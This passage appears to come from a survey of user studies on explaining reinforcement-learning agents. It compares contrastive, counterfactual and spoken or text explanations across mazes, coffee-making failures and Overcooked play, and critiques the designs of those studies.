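Much of the case for contrastive explanations rests on how people explain things to each other. Tests with agents have given mixed results.

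*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared two ways of describing a whole policy in a maze. A complete explanation was a decision tree that gave the agent's action in every state. A contrastive explanation was a tree that gave the action only where the agent differed from Alice, a player whose simple rule people had memorised, and was marked "same as Alice" elsewhere. People used each tree to predict the agent's action.

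The contrastive trees never did significantly better. People took longer with them when both trees were large and when only the contrastive tree was large. When the complete tree was small, they found it easier than the contrastive one. Even a small contrastive tree had no significant advantage over a large complete one. Accuracy was between 72% and 92%, with no significant differences. Narayanan and colleagues think the effort of keeping Alice's rule in mind may explain why the contrastive trees did no better. They excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions, so the results apply mainly to people comfortable with such tasks.

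This does not refute the contrastive answers in StarCraft II, which compare two actions at one moment and don't require people to memorise another policy. It does show a drawback of contrastive explanations, which are shorter only because they rely on something the reader must already know.

There is also some evidence that people want more than the shortest possible answer. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people example explanations and asked what they based their preferences on. People preferred explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. The example scenario was so simple that the best single action was usually obvious, which may have made explanations of single actions seem pointless. The study also measured only preferences, which the Ms. Pac-Man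 results give good reason to distrust.

"Why not" explanations did better in a test with several agents. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) showed people a map on which a task had failed and the conditions that had not been met, then asked them to predict behaviour on a second map. Across the study's different kinds of question, people did better with the paper's explanations than with a baseline that described each agent separately, and they rated the explanations more highly. The paper attributes this to information about how tasks depend on other agents and which events are uncertain. People can look for an unmet condition in a new situation, but they have to work out what "it does the same as Alice" means each time.

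A counterfactual explanation can also describe a different situation instead of a different action. Singh and colleagues tested their reverse world model on 70 people, who had to work out why an agent had failed to make coffee. They answered by choosing an object and what had happened to it from lists that allowed 16 combinations. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. One group also saw a generated image for each snapshot, showing the scene the agent needed.

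| Cause of the failure | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removed a non-essential object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Someone moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Someone blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Someone removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

This is the largest benefit in any of these studies, and people didn't need extra time to get it. They also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort. But the experiment suited the method unusually well. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in a single unchanging scene so that it would fail when something moved. The generated images showed roughly what the original scene looked like, so people could find the cause of the failure by spotting what had changed. An ordinary picture of that scene might have helped just as much. If an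 agent were trained in varied surroundings, there would be no single "correct" scene to show.

*ACTER* (2024) asked people to reason over a longer period. Its method looks for a change to the agent's past actions that would have prevented a failure. Two groups totalling 60 people learned which past action could be changed, but only one group learned what the agent should have done instead. This extra information did not help non-experts diagnose or correct failures. The paper notes that its questions required people to follow long chains of events and connect several states and actions with the outcome.

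The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but their contrasting results are a reason for caution about explaining distant consequences. People did well when they could see the answer by comparing two pictures, but gained nothing from a correct alternative action when they had to work out for themselves how it would have changed the result. A causal chain is meant to supply the steps between the action and the result, though neither study tested whether adding one would have helped.

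Explanations can also show people what would have happened if the agent had chosen a different action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) tested this in two studies of how well people could identify an agent's preferences, and reports benefits from combining these outcomes with a breakdown of the agent's rewards. The paper also notes that the approach is limited when actions are continuous, because changing one action often makes a negligible difference or the agent can easily reverse it.

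### Playing alongside an agent

People had time to think in the studies so far, but *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations during play. Its 38 participants cooked soup with an agent in the game Overcooked. One part of the agent's policy chooses a subtask, such as putting an onion in the pot, and another part carries it out. A program announced the chosen subtask at useful moments, as on-screen text or in a synthetic voice.

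Teams with explanations averaged 114 points, compared with 125 for teams without them. The difference was not significant (p = 0.136), but the study was too small to reliably detect anything less than a large effect, so explanations could still be moderately helpful or harmful.

Teams with explanations also improved faster, by 9.3 points per round compared with 4.6 (p = 0.087), and Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to an agent. But if the average scores cover all four rounds, these teams also started lower. Straight lines with these slopes would rise from about 100 to 128 points with explanations and from 118 to 132 without. The faster improvement may mean only that the explanations distracted people at first.

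Experience may also matter, and most of the participants were regular gamers. In an earlier Minecraft study by Paleja and colleagues, summarised by Fernandes and Sardinha, novices did better with short updates on what the agent was doing, but not with its whole decision tree. Experts did worse with explanations. People still rated agents with explanations more highly, whether or not the explanations had helped.

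The clearest effect in Overcooked was on how people felt about their partner. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who heard spoken explanations rated their bond with the agent at 3.2, compared with 4.3 for text and 4.7 for no explanation. Fernandes and Sardinha think the voice led people to expect a real partner. The agent chooses its subtask again at every time step, so it often announced one thing and did another. Some people in the text group didn't notice the messages until late in the game, but nobody could miss the voice.

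Each announcement was faithful to the agent's computation, since the policy had chosen that subtask at that moment. But it was a poor guide to what the agent would do a few seconds later, which is what a teammate needs to know. A causal chain that runs through the agent's future actions carries the same risk. A teammate told that the agent is building depots so that it can build barracks will expect barracks, and the explanation will help only if the agent goes on to build them.
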